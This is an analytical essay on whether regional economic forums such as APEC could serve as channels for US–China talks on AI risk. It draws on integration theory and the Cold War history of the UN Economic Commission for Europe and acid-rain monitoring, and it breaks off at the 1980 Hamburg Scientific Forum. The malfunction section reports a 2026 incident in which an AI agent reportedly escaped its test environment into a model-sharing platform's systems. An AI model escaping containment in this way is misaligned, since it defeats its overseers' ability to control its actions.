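# Regional economic forums as channels for US–China communication on AI risk

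## What is a regional economic forum, and what would talking about AI risk there involve?

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, including the United States and China, whose governments meet to lower barriers to trade and investment. Ministers founded it in 1989. It has no security mandate and makes no binding law, but American and Chinese leaders have used its yearly summits to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did so in California in 2023 and in Peru in 2024, and Donald Trump and Xi did so in Shenzhen in November 2026.

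Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi said the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence", his name for AI, with farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. Both remarks come from Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, an account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Although Trump was willing to discuss AI with Xi, he vowed the same day, in the closed session of all the APEC leaders, to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*.

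### How APEC works

APEC was deliberately designed to be weak. When Australia proposed the forum in 1989, Southeast Asian governments feared that it would rival their own association, ASEAN, or erode their sovereignty. According to *From Poster Child to Orphan*, Ravenhill's (2007) history of APEC's rise and decline, they consented on the condition that APEC would decide by consensus, leave compliance voluntary and meet in an ASEAN country every other year. The first two rules remain central to *How we work*, APEC's description of itself. Every member's view carries equal weight, and no decision is legally binding.

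Most of APEC's work happens far below the leaders. In working groups and expert groups, officials and specialists compare practice, carry out research and run training on subjects such as energy, health and the digital economy. Four committees sit above these groups, covering trade and investment, economic and technical cooperation, structural reform, and the budget. Senior officials from the 21 economies supervise all of this at three or four meetings a year, according to APEC's *Working Level*, and draft recommendations for ministers. Foreign and trade ministers meet annually, and ministers for finance, energy and other fields meet separately. The leaders have met almost every year since 1993, when Bill Clinton took up a proposal by the Australian prime minister Paul Keating, and they normally end with a declaration that sets priorities for the working and expert groups.

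APEC's host changes every year, and the host's officials chair the senior officials' meetings and choose the themes. China, the host for 2026, placed AI under innovation and planned a ministerial meeting on digital matters and AI, according to the National Center for APEC, an American business association. The next host can choose other priorities. A small secretariat in Singapore provides some continuity, but members together contribute only US$5 million a year. Ravenhill complained in 2007 that projects tended to start when a government department had a favorite theme and a little money, and that they often ended as seminars with little output.

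APEC has two further arms outside government. The APEC Business Advisory Council, which dates from 1995, has up to three business people from each economy and reports to the leaders, and more than 50 research institutions form a network of APEC study centres, according to *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation*, a page by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. Academics, business people and officials acting in a private capacity also meet in an older body, the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council, which China joined in 1986, five years before it joined APEC. The economist Andrew Elek told an Australian Senate inquiry that this council was a relatively risk-free place to test ideas, according to the Australian Parliament's *Australia and APEC* (1999). Diplomats call such talks Track 2. The participants can float a proposal because none of them can commit a government to it.

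### Taiwan and the missing security agenda

APEC calls its members "member economies" rather than states. According to ICAS (2023), the founders chose the word because some governments in the region had no diplomatic relations with one another, and the term allowed all of them to join. China, Hong Kong and Taiwan joined together in November 1991, after South Korean mediation. Before then, Taiwanese representatives with ministerial titles had never sat at an international meeting with ministers from China, according to the Australian Parliament's *Asia Pacific Economic Cooperation* (1999).

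Taiwan takes part in APEC as "Chinese Taipei", and a 1991 memorandum allows it to send only ministers in charge of economic affairs, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *APEC's Continued Salience for Taiwanese Diplomacy* (2021). No Taiwanese president has attended a leaders' meeting, so presidents send envoys, often businessmen. China and Taiwan still dispute what the memorandum means. Before the Shenzhen summit, a Chinese spokesperson said Taiwan could come if it followed the one-China principle, the memorandum and established practice, according to the Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026). Taiwan's foreign ministry says the memorandum it signed does not mention that principle, Taiwan News reported.

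This arrangement makes a formal security agenda very unlikely. Governments discuss security as states, so if Taiwan took part on equal terms, China would be conceding that Taiwan is a state. Leaving Taiwan out would break the rule of equal participation. Because decisions require consensus, one objection is enough to keep security off the agenda. This is an inference from the rules, but it fits the Los Angeles Times (1995) account of the founders' agreement to stick to economic issues, decide by consensus and avoid the word "nations". Taiwan was only one reason for that agreement, as some Asian leaders also suspected APEC of being a Western device for controlling the region.

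APEC has departed from its convention of keeping to economic issues when somebody could present a security problem as a trade problem. After the attacks of September 2001, it set up a counter-terrorism task force and a programme for secure trade at the urging of President George W. Bush. Some members resisted, and by 2003 they were objecting that security was pushing economic business aside, according to Dawn's *N. Korea, security dominate APEC moot* (2003). In 2022 the leaders' declaration mentioned the war in Ukraine but stated in the same paragraph that APEC "is not the forum to resolve security issues" (APEC, 2022). An AI danger that officials can describe as fraud or unsafe products therefore has a chance of reaching the agenda, while the military balance has almost no chance.

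Taiwan's presence is also an asset for talks on AI, though. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, was Taiwan's envoy for the fifth time in 2021. Few other bodies bring together the US, China and Taiwan. No rule limits what leaders say to each other in private, and Xi raised Taiwan with Trump in Shenzhen.

### Other bodies that include both powers

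The United States and China also belong to the East Asia Summit, an annual meeting of ASEAN's members with eight partner countries. It covers politics and security as well as trade, but China tries to keep economics first. According to the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, Beijing has treated the growth of security topics there as a departure from the summit's original purpose. The ASEAN Regional Forum was designed to deal with security. The United Nations Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific deals with development, and heads of government do not meet there each year. Taiwan has no seat in any of the three.

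The G20, a group of large economies from every continent, is not regional, but like APEC it has an economic brief, a rotating host, a non-binding declaration and a yearly summit that American and Chinese presidents often attend. Neither president went in 2025, but Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20's Miami summit in December 2026. Unlike APEC, the G20 does not include Taiwan and has no permanent secretariat. In 2022 the two groups met within days of each other, and Rappler noted that the APEC leaders' wording on Ukraine echoed the G20's. If talks on AI go equally well at a G20 summit, APEC is probably useful mainly as a scheduled occasion for the two countries' leaders to meet.

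### Low politics, high politics and the terms in between

Scholars of international relations call trade, standards and technical matters "low politics", and war, security and sovereignty "high politics". APEC's long-running arrangement by which one economy accepts laboratory tests of products from another is low politics. The talks on nuclear arms that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin planned for the day of the Shenzhen summit are high politics. Ravenhill points out that technical work provokes little controversy because it has a low profile, but that politicians have little interest in it for the same reason.

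A confidence-building measure is a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting the rival's forces. For example, in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the countries of the two Cold War blocs agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. They could still hold the exercises, but the other side had less reason to mistake one for an invasion. In technical confidence-building, specialists work toward the same goal by agreeing on definitions, exchanging data or running the same tests.

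Export controls are limits that a state places on selling certain goods or technology abroad. The most relevant here are American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which Washington tightened again around the time of the Shenzhen summit, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). China has its own controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic parts require. AI fits poorly into the older division between economic and security issues, because chips are ordinary commercial products that both governments also treat as a source of military power.

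### What governments mean by AI risk

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, sorts the risks of advanced AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) uses these categories as an agenda for US–China talks. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and her essay shows what a well-placed Chinese scholar thinks the two governments could exchange.

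Misuse means that people use a working AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a power grid or making a pathogen. To judge this danger, each government would need to know what the other country's best models allow an unskilled person to do, what safeguards they have, and which models anyone can download. After an attack, it would also need to know whether a government or a criminal gang was responsible. Xiao suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity. Drawing up these lists would be easier than sharing what models can do, because disclosing how much a model helps a criminal hacker also reveals how much it would help a military one.

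Malfunction covers systems that fail or act against their operators' intentions, up to a loss of human control. Xiao cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and engineers contained it with help from an open model by the Chinese company Z.ai. In such a case, a rival needs to learn within hours that the event is an accident, which system is involved and whether anyone has stopped it, because a stray cyber action can look like a hostile one. Over years, it also needs to understand how the other side tests models before release and what it counts as a serious incident. Xiao proposes emergency contact points in designated agencies for urgent communication, similar to the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026. To build the longer-term understanding, she wants a joint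 technical working group that meets regularly.

Systemic risks, such as lost jobs, changes in schooling and harm to children, come from wide use of AI even when every system works as its makers intended. To discuss them, the two countries would need to share little more than statistics and an honest account of which policies have helped. Xiao thinks this may be the least sensitive category of risk and so the easiest place to show goodwill, but she sees misuse as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Her judgements differ because the subjects that are easiest to discuss carry little of the danger.

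Her version of the scheme limits misuse to non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. This leaves a large gap, because it excludes what each government may do with AI in war or espionage. Those are the uses rivals fear most from each other, and they are high politics by any definition.

### Three uses of a forum

A forum can serve first as a meeting place. Keating argued for leaders' meetings on the ground that leaders could discuss anything once they sat down together, and Ravenhill notes that APEC has given American and Chinese leaders a place to meet when relations were tense. Before the 2014 Beijing summit, the World Economic Forum (2014) similarly wrote that the summit mattered less for APEC's agenda than for what happened on the sidelines. A regional forum provides a date and a reason to travel, so neither president has to ask the other for a meeting. Any agreement they reach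 is bilateral, and the two governments have to carry it out without the forum's help.

APEC's second use is to produce shared text. The leaders' declaration needs the assent of all 21 economies, including Taiwan, and is not legally binding. At the 2025 summit in South Korea, the leaders endorsed an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which deals mainly with adopting the technology and investing in it. Ravenhill strongly criticizes this side of APEC, saying each host looks for "announceables". Such text can still matter if another body makes it binding. In a discussion published by Brookings (2025), one speaker called APEC a successful laboratory for trade ideas that the World Trade Organization (WTO) later took up, and gave as the main example the agreement that freed trade in information technology. Ravenhill gives APEC a smaller role, saying that Canada, the European Union, Japan and the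 United States proposed the agreement and most APEC members supported it. In both accounts, APEC gathered support for rules that the WTO made.

Third, a forum can host technical working groups, where the same specialists return year after year and learn how their counterparts define a term or run a test. Any technical confidence-building in APEC would happen in these groups. The committees and groups already exist, but one on testing the most advanced AI models would depend on small budgets and the interest of each new host. It would also be open to all 21 economies, most of which build no such models. American and Chinese engineers would have to compare their methods in front of all the other delegations, including Taipei's.

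## Why might a forum about trade help rivals build confidence, and why might it not?

The hope that specialists who share a routine task will make their governments less wary of each other is much older than APEC. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, set it out in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. He wanted governments to set up international bodies for particular jobs, such as running railways or shipping, and to let each body's powers follow from its job, rather than begin by drafting a world constitution. He thought that as people came to depend on more of these bodies, they would have more to lose from war. Scholars call this idea functionalism. Even Hans Morgenthau, the American theorist best known for tracing politics to the pursuit of power, thought it made sense, and he wrote an introduction to a new edition in the mid-1960s.

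Functionalism appeals to rivals because they can cooperate without first settling their main quarrel. Two governments that disagree about Taiwan can still agree on how to test a medical device.

### Spillover

Mitrany expected practical need to spread cooperation from one task to the next. Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, tried to explain who would spread it. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had pooled control of two industries, and paid close attention to interest groups, parties and officials. He argued that cooperation in some fields leads to cooperation in others, an effect he called "spillover", as Ziegler explains. In functional spillover, the first agreement works badly until governments also reach agreement in a neighbouring field. A common market in steel, for instance, is of limited use if railways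 charge more to carry foreign steel than domestic steel.

Two trade ministries might start by trying to accept each other's safety certificates for AI products. They would need a common definition of a test, then of a failure, and then perhaps a rule about reporting serious failures to each other. By that last step, they would be exchanging information that matters in an accident, although neither side set out to negotiate about security.

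But Haas's argument depended on European conditions. He assumed that people pursue their interests through "whatever means are made available by the prevailing democratic order" (quoted in Ziegler). European companies and unions could lobby, vote and sue for further integration. Chinese companies have far fewer ways of pressing their government, and American companies have little reason to lobby for shared AI rules with China if they would rather keep their methods secret. European integration also had a permanent staff with its own powers, while APEC has a small secretariat.

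In Haas (1961), *International Integration*, Haas asked whether techniques developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, at a time when the nation-state was retreating in Europe and advancing in Africa and Asia. By the mid-1970s he considered his own theory obsolete, but later scholars have been kinder to it. Walter Mattli, who traced how Haas's thinking about other regions developed, judges that several of his insights apply well beyond Europe but that flaws of method weakened some of his later work. Rosamond (2005), *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, presents Haas as a more flexible thinker than the usual summaries of spillover suggest. Part of the trouble is that different writers have used "spillover" to mean different things, as Niemann and Schmitter (2009) complain. Spillover is therefore best treated as something that may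 happen where organised groups want it and have the means to press for it.

### Communities of experts

Ernst Haas's son Peter shifted attention from interest groups to specialists. Peter Haas (1992), *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on the subject, defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for deciding whether a finding is valid, and practices for dealing with the problem.

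A community of specialists gains influence in stages. Officials face a problem they do not understand, often after a shock has disturbed their habits. They ask specialists to explain its causes and consequences, and use the explanation to work out their own country's interests. If specialists in several countries give the same explanation, the governments' policies tend to converge. Once members of the community hold posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views can outlast the original crisis.

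The example closest to AI safety is nuclear arms control. According to Emanuel Adler (1992), *The emergence of cooperation*, an American community of experts played a key part in creating the international understanding and practice of arms control. No leader had experienced a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations came from theories and abstract models that the experts supplied. Adler follows these ideas from their American origins into Washington's policy, then to the Soviet Union, and finally into the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Governments are in a similar position with loss of control over advanced AI, because they also have to rely on specialists' models of something that has not happened on a large scale.

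Adler's account only partly supports the case for a forum like APEC. The ideas it describes developed and gained acceptance in one country before spreading to its rival. They spread because Soviet specialists encountered them and Soviet leaders found them useful, and neither required a trade forum.

Experts' ability to build confidence is also limited because much of the mistrust between rivals concerns intentions. Peter Haas defines the information that experts provide as descriptions of physical or social processes and the likely results of acting on them, not guesses about other governments' intentions. American and Chinese engineers could therefore agree on how an AI agent might escape from a test environment, but they could not tell either government whether the other was planning to release one on purpose.

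### The practical case for summits

Diplomats can defend summits without relying on a theory of economic integration. At a forum, neither president has to ask for a meeting, and the meeting can be small. Two leaders or middle-ranking officials can talk for twenty minutes between sessions, and neither government has to announce a failure if nothing comes of it. This lowers the risk of raising an awkward subject early, before either side has a position to defend.

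A summit also gives officials a deadline. Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist and critic of Jean Monnet, wrote in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966) that Monnet, the French planner behind the Coal and Steel Community, relied on deadlines and on package deals that traded a concession in one field for a gain in another. Officials who have left a draft unfinished for months have to finish it or drop it when their leaders are about to meet. The same pressure produces the empty "announceables" that Ravenhill found in APEC, so a deadline is useful mainly when officials already have something substantial to finish.

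No published study appears to have measured whether meetings on the sidelines of economic forums lead rivals to share more technical information, so the practical case for such meetings rests on diplomats' experience and single episodes. A statistical study would be difficult. APEC's leaders have met only about thirty times since 1993, so American and Chinese presidents have had few chances to meet there. APEC's 21 economies form 210 pairs, but few of these are rivals. Leaders are also more likely to meet a rival when relations are already improving, so a simple comparison of pairs that met with pairs that did not would overstate the meetings' effect.

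The fixed calendar partly gets around this problem, because the date of a summit does not depend on how two members are getting on. If governments concluded technical agreements much more often in the weeks before a summit than during the rest of the year, the deadline would probably be having an effect. This would not be conclusive, since officials may hold back finished work so that their leaders can announce it.

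### Where vital interests begin

Hoffmann wrote his essay after the French president Charles de Gaulle began boycotting the institutions of the European Community in 1965. He contrasted two ways governments might reason. Under what he called the logic of integration, a government accepts a loss on one issue because it expects to gain overall. Under the logic of diversity, no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss on a vital issue, and governments prefer to rely on themselves. He thought the logic of integration could govern economic welfare, but the logic of diversity would prevail in high politics.

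Monnet's followers assumed that they could reduce national sovereignty little by little, like eating an artichoke leaf by leaf. Hoffmann replied that an artichoke has a heart, meaning that governments become more watchful as the process nears the powers they most want to keep. This is the crux of his dispute with Ernst Haas. If Haas is right, each technical agreement between rivals makes the next one easier, whereas Hoffmann's argument implies that each one makes the next harder by bringing the talks nearer to something that neither side will give up. On Hoffmann's view, two governments could discuss the labelling of AI products for years without trouble and then stop as soon as someone asked for test results on cyber weapons.

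Two other parts of Hoffmann's argument apply to the United States and China. He thought that functional cooperation suits small countries better than large ones, because welfare matters take up more of a small country's politics and small countries do worst in ordinary bargaining between governments. International officials facing great powers, he wrote, are "a bit like Jonases trying to turn whales into jellyfish". He also warned that disagreement over vital matters can spread to economic ones, so technical talks are not protected from political disputes merely because they are technical.

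In a 2022 H-Diplo forum on Hoffmann's work, Kiran Klaus Patel, a historian of European integration, defends Hoffmann's insistence on national interests but argues that he underestimated how far integration changed the member states. Patel also notes that in 1982 Hoffmann qualified his sharp distinction between low and high politics. In the same forum, the political scientist Tommaso Pavone faults Hoffmann for overlooking the lawyers and judges who gradually built a European legal order. These corrections rest on Europe's common institutions and courts. APEC has nothing comparable, so Hoffmann's original argument fits it better than it fits the European Union.

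The evidence that Peter Haas reviews is also discouraging, and it carries extra weight because he believes that experts matter. Early studies of technical coordination found that governments were no more willing to give up autonomy in technical fields than in security, and became less willing as they noticed the political drawbacks. Haas concludes that, contrary to Mitrany's hopes, outcomes on technical issues "proved little different from those of more conventional high politics". He adds that politics tends to decide the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and experts are divided. AI specialists disagree sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are, so a joint working group might repeat that disagreement instead of resolving it.

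### Weak text, absent ministries and agreements made elsewhere

Even when every member is cooperative, a declaration that needs everyone's assent can go no further than the most reluctant government will allow, and drafters usually get past an objection by making the wording vaguer. Hoffmann saw some value in this ambiguity, because it allows people with different aims to work together as long as nobody has to choose between those aims. Governments can agree that AI should be safe and under human control without making such a choice, for example, but a requirement to report accidents within a day would force one and probably end the consensus.

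Rivals also need to send the right people. Foreign and trade ministries lead most APEC work, but companies, intelligence services and specialised testing bodies hold the most sensitive knowledge about advanced AI. A trade official may be glad to discuss a dangerous capability but has no authority to disclose one. Peter Haas reports that governments spread their work across more ministries, from about 12 per country around 1950 to nearly 18 by 1975. Many foreign ministries, he adds, resisted when technical ministries moved into their areas of responsibility. Such resistance alone could make a working group on AI fail, even without a quarrel between Washington and Beijing.

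Critics of summits go further and argue that leaders only record what their officials have settled elsewhere. This is often true, since leaders rarely draft technical text. Defenders can reply that the officials might never have settled it without the summit as a deadline. That argument would apply to the G20 as much as to APEC.

### Three tests

Both sides can find episodes that suit them, so a fair judgement has to ask the same three questions of every case.

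One test is whether either rival gave the other technical information or practices that it had not shared before, such as a data set, a definition that both sides went on to use, a test procedure or a warning about an accident. A joint statement that the subject is important does not count, and neither does information that each side could already read in the other's journals. This test separates confidence-building by specialists from the goodwill that any friendly meeting produces.

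One test of an exchange is whether it survives a political crisis. Ernst Haas would expect the people who benefit from the exchange to defend it, while Hoffmann would expect the quarrel to spread to it. The useful evidence is whether meetings went ahead at the same level and data kept arriving in the months after a war, a spying scandal or a round of sanctions. An exchange that has never been through a crisis has not passed this test, however well it runs.

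Whether the forum caused the exchange or only hosted it depends on what the two governments would probably have done without it. If they had already begun negotiating through another channel, the forum provided little more than a venue. If its staff drafted the text, or its schedule forced a decision that officials had been avoiding, it deserves some of the credit. Dated drafts are the best evidence, because wording that was final before the delegations arrived came from somewhere else.

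## What did the Cold War's East–West economic commission achieve on sensitive matters?

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has the fullest record of rivals doing technical work inside an economic body. The UN's Economic and Social Council set it up on 28 March 1947 to help rebuild the continent, and both blocs stayed in it throughout the Cold War. According to CVCE's *The Economic Commission for Europe*, it was the only post-war European organisation that included every country on the continent, and the United States and Canada also took part. Like APEC, it dealt with economics and had no power to compel its members.

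The Commission lost its main task almost at once because Washington launched the Marshall Plan in 1947 and Western Europe ran its side of the plan through a separate body in Paris. Berg (2025) writes that this sidelined the Commission, although it still helped to distribute coal, promote trade and develop technical cooperation.

### How the Commission worked

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal led the Commission's staff in Geneva from 1947 to 1957 and later described its methods in *Twenty Years of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe* (Myrdal, 1968). Technical committees met in private, published no documents and kept no summary records, so delegates had only the wording of the final report to argue about. The committees had no formal rules of procedure and never voted. Myrdal saw no point in voting, because governments that agreed on something could cooperate while the others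 stayed out. His staff cancelled meetings that seemed unlikely to produce results and refused to write studies they thought useless. They also avoided publicity, since many countries at the time regarded East–West cooperation as almost subversive.

The Commission's working parties began with modest subjects such as shortages of ball bearings, conveyor belts and ceramic insulators, while its transport committee sorted out railway wagons that the war had scattered across Europe. For the first five or six years, though, the Eastern governments took little part. In autumn 1947 a Soviet diplomat declined places on at least four sub-committees, in one case citing the unusual width of Soviet railway tracks. Myrdal could have let the Commission become a Western organisation, which would have given it more to do, but he kept the Eastern seats open. *A Pan-European Economic Space with the European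 Community at Its Core* (Romano, 2026) gives a slightly more positive account of these years, describing Polish and Czechoslovak delegates as quite active in the technical committees.

Stalin died in March 1953, and from 1954 all the socialist governments participated fully in the commission. In 1953 and 1954, Myrdal's staff held confidential consultations on trade, which they presented as meetings between Myrdal and individual experts. Trade between the blocs then rose quickly. Myrdal claims some of the credit, but he says the political climate was already changing.

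Statistics were harder, because the Soviet government treated much of its economic data as secret. The Commission's economists gathered what they could from Soviet newspapers and technical journals. In 1952 Myrdal asked for publications that ordinary exporters did not supply, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences later arranged for 36 more journals to reach the UN library in Geneva. Over time, committees published regular figures on production, consumption and trade across Europe, and government statisticians from both blocs worked towards common definitions. In transport, a 1958 agreement allowed countries to accept each other's approval of vehicle parts such as headlamps. Romano quotes an estimate of hundreds of such narrow agreements over the Commission's first two decades.

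The Commission's staff put much of their skill into managing disputes about status. The West German environment agency had its offices in West Berlin, and whenever its experts came to Geneva, the two German governments, the Soviet Union and one of the Western powers exchanged formal protests. According to former officials writing in *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke 2004), a history by participants in the air pollution talks, the staff gradually turned the dispute into a ritual. They circulated a list of participants that left out cities and institutions when necessary, each side read out a standard statement, and the staff attached both statements to the report. APEC handled a comparable problem by admitting Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei".

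### What the Western embargo kept off the table

While the Commission was trying to revive trade between the blocs, the United States and its allies were restricting it. They did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, which *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes as an informal multilateral organisation. COCOM started work on 1 January 1950. It had no connection with the UN, and the communist governments were not members.

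Its members argued constantly about how much to ban. Time's *TRADE* reported that five months of negotiation had cut the list from 181 embargoed items to 118. In another review, of about 120 strategic items, specialists examined dozens of entries one by one, but the members could not agree on five in electronics, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The embargo also conflicted with the wishes of many non-communist countries that wanted to stay out of the Cold War, and often to trade with Eastern Europe, according to Jensen-Eriksen's *No room for neutrality?* (2019).

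The Commission could not negotiate any of this. Soviet delegates denounced the embargo at its annual sessions, but only the governments in COCOM could change the list. The Commission's trade committee worked instead on contracts, arbitration and administrative obstacles, but that work also stalled. In 1970 its staff presented a report on practices in both East and West that held back trade, and each side blamed the other's practices. Romano recounts that the committee debated the matter for years.

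Socialist delegations also refused to recognise the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, which had taken over trade policy from its member states. At a meeting in October 1971 they acted as if its representative had not spoken. Myrdal thought the embargo had begun to break down after 1954, but he complained in 1968 that large East–West projects were "not even contemplated as a practical possibility". The Commission could ease trade in goods that both blocs were willing to exchange, but it had no influence over the technologies the West withheld.

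### Helsinki and acid rain

In 1975, at the height of détente, 35 states concluded the Helsinki Final Act. Its negotiators had divided their subjects into three "baskets". Basket I covered security, including advance notice of military manoeuvres. Basket II covered economics, science and technology, and the environment, and Basket III covered humanitarian and other contacts. The Final Act named the Economic Commission as the place to carry out parts of Basket II, so governments could take up these subjects in Geneva without reopening the arguments about armies and human rights.

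The subjects did not stay separate for long. The Soviet government soon proposed a series of high-level European conferences, including one on the environment. Several Western governments, citing Soviet human rights violations, dismissed the idea as propaganda and resisted it for four years, according to Valentin Sokolovsky, the Soviet negotiator, in Sliggers and Kakebeeke.

Norway and Sweden, however, had a real problem that suited the Soviet proposal. Sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories that burn coal and oil can travel across several countries before it comes down as acid rain, and fish were disappearing from Scandinavian lakes. A 1970s study by the OECD, the organisation of Western industrial economies, had shown that emissions in one European country measurably affected the air and rain in others, and that Western Europe could not deal with the problem alone.

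In 1976, a task force of the Economic Commission planned a region-wide monitoring network, later known as EMEP (the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme). Its steering body first met on 31 August 1977 and chose a Dutch chairman, with deputies from Hungary, Sweden, the Soviet Union and Britain. Rothschild (2016) calls EMEP the first concrete collaboration between the two blocs after Helsinki, and argues that worries about national security and sharing data with an enemy strongly influenced it.

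The Soviet Union had its own reasons to take part. Soviet scientists calculated that several times more acid pollution entered the European part of the country from the west than left it in that direction. They estimated the yearly damage to farming in the affected regions at more than $150 million. When Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Norway's environment minister, visited the Soviet Union in 1978, the two governments agreed to press together for a convention. Norway would seek support from the other Nordic countries, and the Soviet Union from its allies.

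### What the Soviet Union gave and what it withheld

To find out where acid rain came from, EMEP's modellers divided Europe into a grid and estimated how much sulphur dioxide came from each square. Their model followed masses of air from these sources, allowed for chemical changes on the way, and calculated how much sulphur would fall in each place. Stations across Europe sampled the air and rain, so researchers could compare the calculated amounts with the measured ones.

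The Soviet government was willing to report its total national emissions but not the emissions of each grid square. Sokolovsky explains in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that the grid figures would have revealed how Soviet industry was distributed, which the government kept secret for political and military reasons. He adds that the United States had similar objections and did not commit to giving EMEP such data either.

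Soviet specialists found a way round this. They had their own model of how winds carry pollution, which they had tested on the fallout from nuclear explosions. They offered to run it in Moscow on their own figures and hand over only the results for the country's western border. The Soviet delegate described the plan at an informal meeting in Oslo in November 1978. Moscow would report the amount of sulphur crossing each 150-kilometre stretch of the border at least every six hours, separating Soviet pollution from pollution from other countries, and sulphur dioxide from sulphate particles. A Norwegian centre would supply the same kind of figures for air moving east. In effect, Western modellers could treat the border itself as the source of the pollution without knowing where the factories behind it stood.

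Soviet, Norwegian and American experts concluded that they could compare the results of the two centres, and the negotiators wrote the arrangement into the convention. The Moscow centre also made these calculations for the Soviet Union's allies until 1991.

Some national laboratories sent EMEP their results late or incomplete, and its experts at first found it hard to get permission to visit measuring stations in some Eastern countries. Rigorous comparisons between laboratories and visits to stations gradually made the results more consistent.

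This work produced tables showing how much of each country's pollution fell on every other country. According to the table for 2000, which Sliggers and Kakebeeke reproduce, about 74,300 tonnes of sulphur fell on Norway. Only 3,700 tonnes came from Norwegian sources, compared with 13,300 tonnes from Britain and 5,900 tonnes from Russia. Many governments had reservations about such tables in EMEP's early days but came to accept them as a basis for negotiation.

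*Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (di Primio, 1996) examines how far these methods could expose a government that reported false figures. The measurements confirmed the general trends that governments reported, such as a slow fall in the acidity of rain. But when the model and the measurements disagreed, the cause could be a weakness in the model, a poor measurement or a false report. EMEP's centres were national laboratories, and no international body had its own inspectors or monitoring network. Without continuous measurement at every source, di Primio writes, there is "no way to be sure that the reported data are trustworthy". He contrasts this with arms control, where governments regard an agreement as dead if they can no longer follow closely what the other side is doing.

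### From a weak convention to a 30 per cent cut

EMEP's first results helped produce a convention. British delegates had doubted that acid rain crossed borders, but preliminary data at the end of 1978 made that position hard to maintain. West Germany and France then argued that the problem was not urgent for all of Europe, but they too gave way. On 13 November 1979, 34 governments and the European Economic Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution.

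The convention demanded very little of its signatories, who promised only to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce" air pollution. Norway and Sweden had wanted specific cuts, but most Western governments refused, partly because they did not believe the East would carry them out. Some Western countries also insisted on leaving out any provision for later protocols. In Sliggers and Kakebeeke, the Swedish negotiator Lars Björkbom says that governments on both sides wanted a subject the blocs could keep discussing without endangering the balance between them, and that few had urgent environmental aims.

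The Nordic countries tried again in June 1983, three months after the convention came into force, with a proposal to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. By then, forest damage in West Germany had changed its government's position. The American and British delegations objected that the science did not justify the figure of 30 per cent. Sokolovsky, who was chairing the meeting, adjourned it to consult the other Warsaw Pact delegations while everyone was still in the room. All but one of them then did not rule out the proposal.

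Sokolovsky's own explanation is that Soviet planners were already replacing coal and oil with natural gas and expected emissions in the European part of the country to fall by at least 43 per cent by 1993. Björkbom suspects that the Soviet Union also hoped a concession on acid rain would widen the split over the new American missiles that NATO was about to station in West Germany, which many West Germans opposed. He admits that nobody has revealed what the major powers said to one another when they settled the matter in Munich in June 1984.

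About twenty countries signed the sulphur protocol in Helsinki in July 1985, though participants' accounts range from 19 to 21. They promised to cut either their national sulphur emissions or the amounts crossing their borders by at least 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. The second option suited the Soviet Union, which could keep measuring its sulphur at the border. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join.

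Every party met the target, and together they cut their emissions by more than half. Yet many of them would have made large cuts without the protocol, through gas, nuclear power, new filters and, in Eastern Europe, industrial collapse. Some countries that had not signed did about as well. In *European acid rain* (1993), the political scientist Marc Levy called what the protocols may have added "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that show publicly who has pledged money. On his reading, the protocols worked mainly as a public register of the governments that had accepted a standard, which put pressure on those that had not. This works only if governments mind being seen to lag behind and others believe the emission figures.

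### The Hamburg Scientific Forum

The Helsinki Final Act had also provided for a "Scientific Forum", a meeting of leading scientists from all the signatory states. It opened in Hamburg on 18 February 1980, less than two months after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan on 25 December. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had condemned the invasion in interviews with Western journalists. According to sakharov.space's *Gorky Exile*, Soviet authorities detained him on 22 January, stripped him of his state awards and exiled him to the closed city of Gorky.

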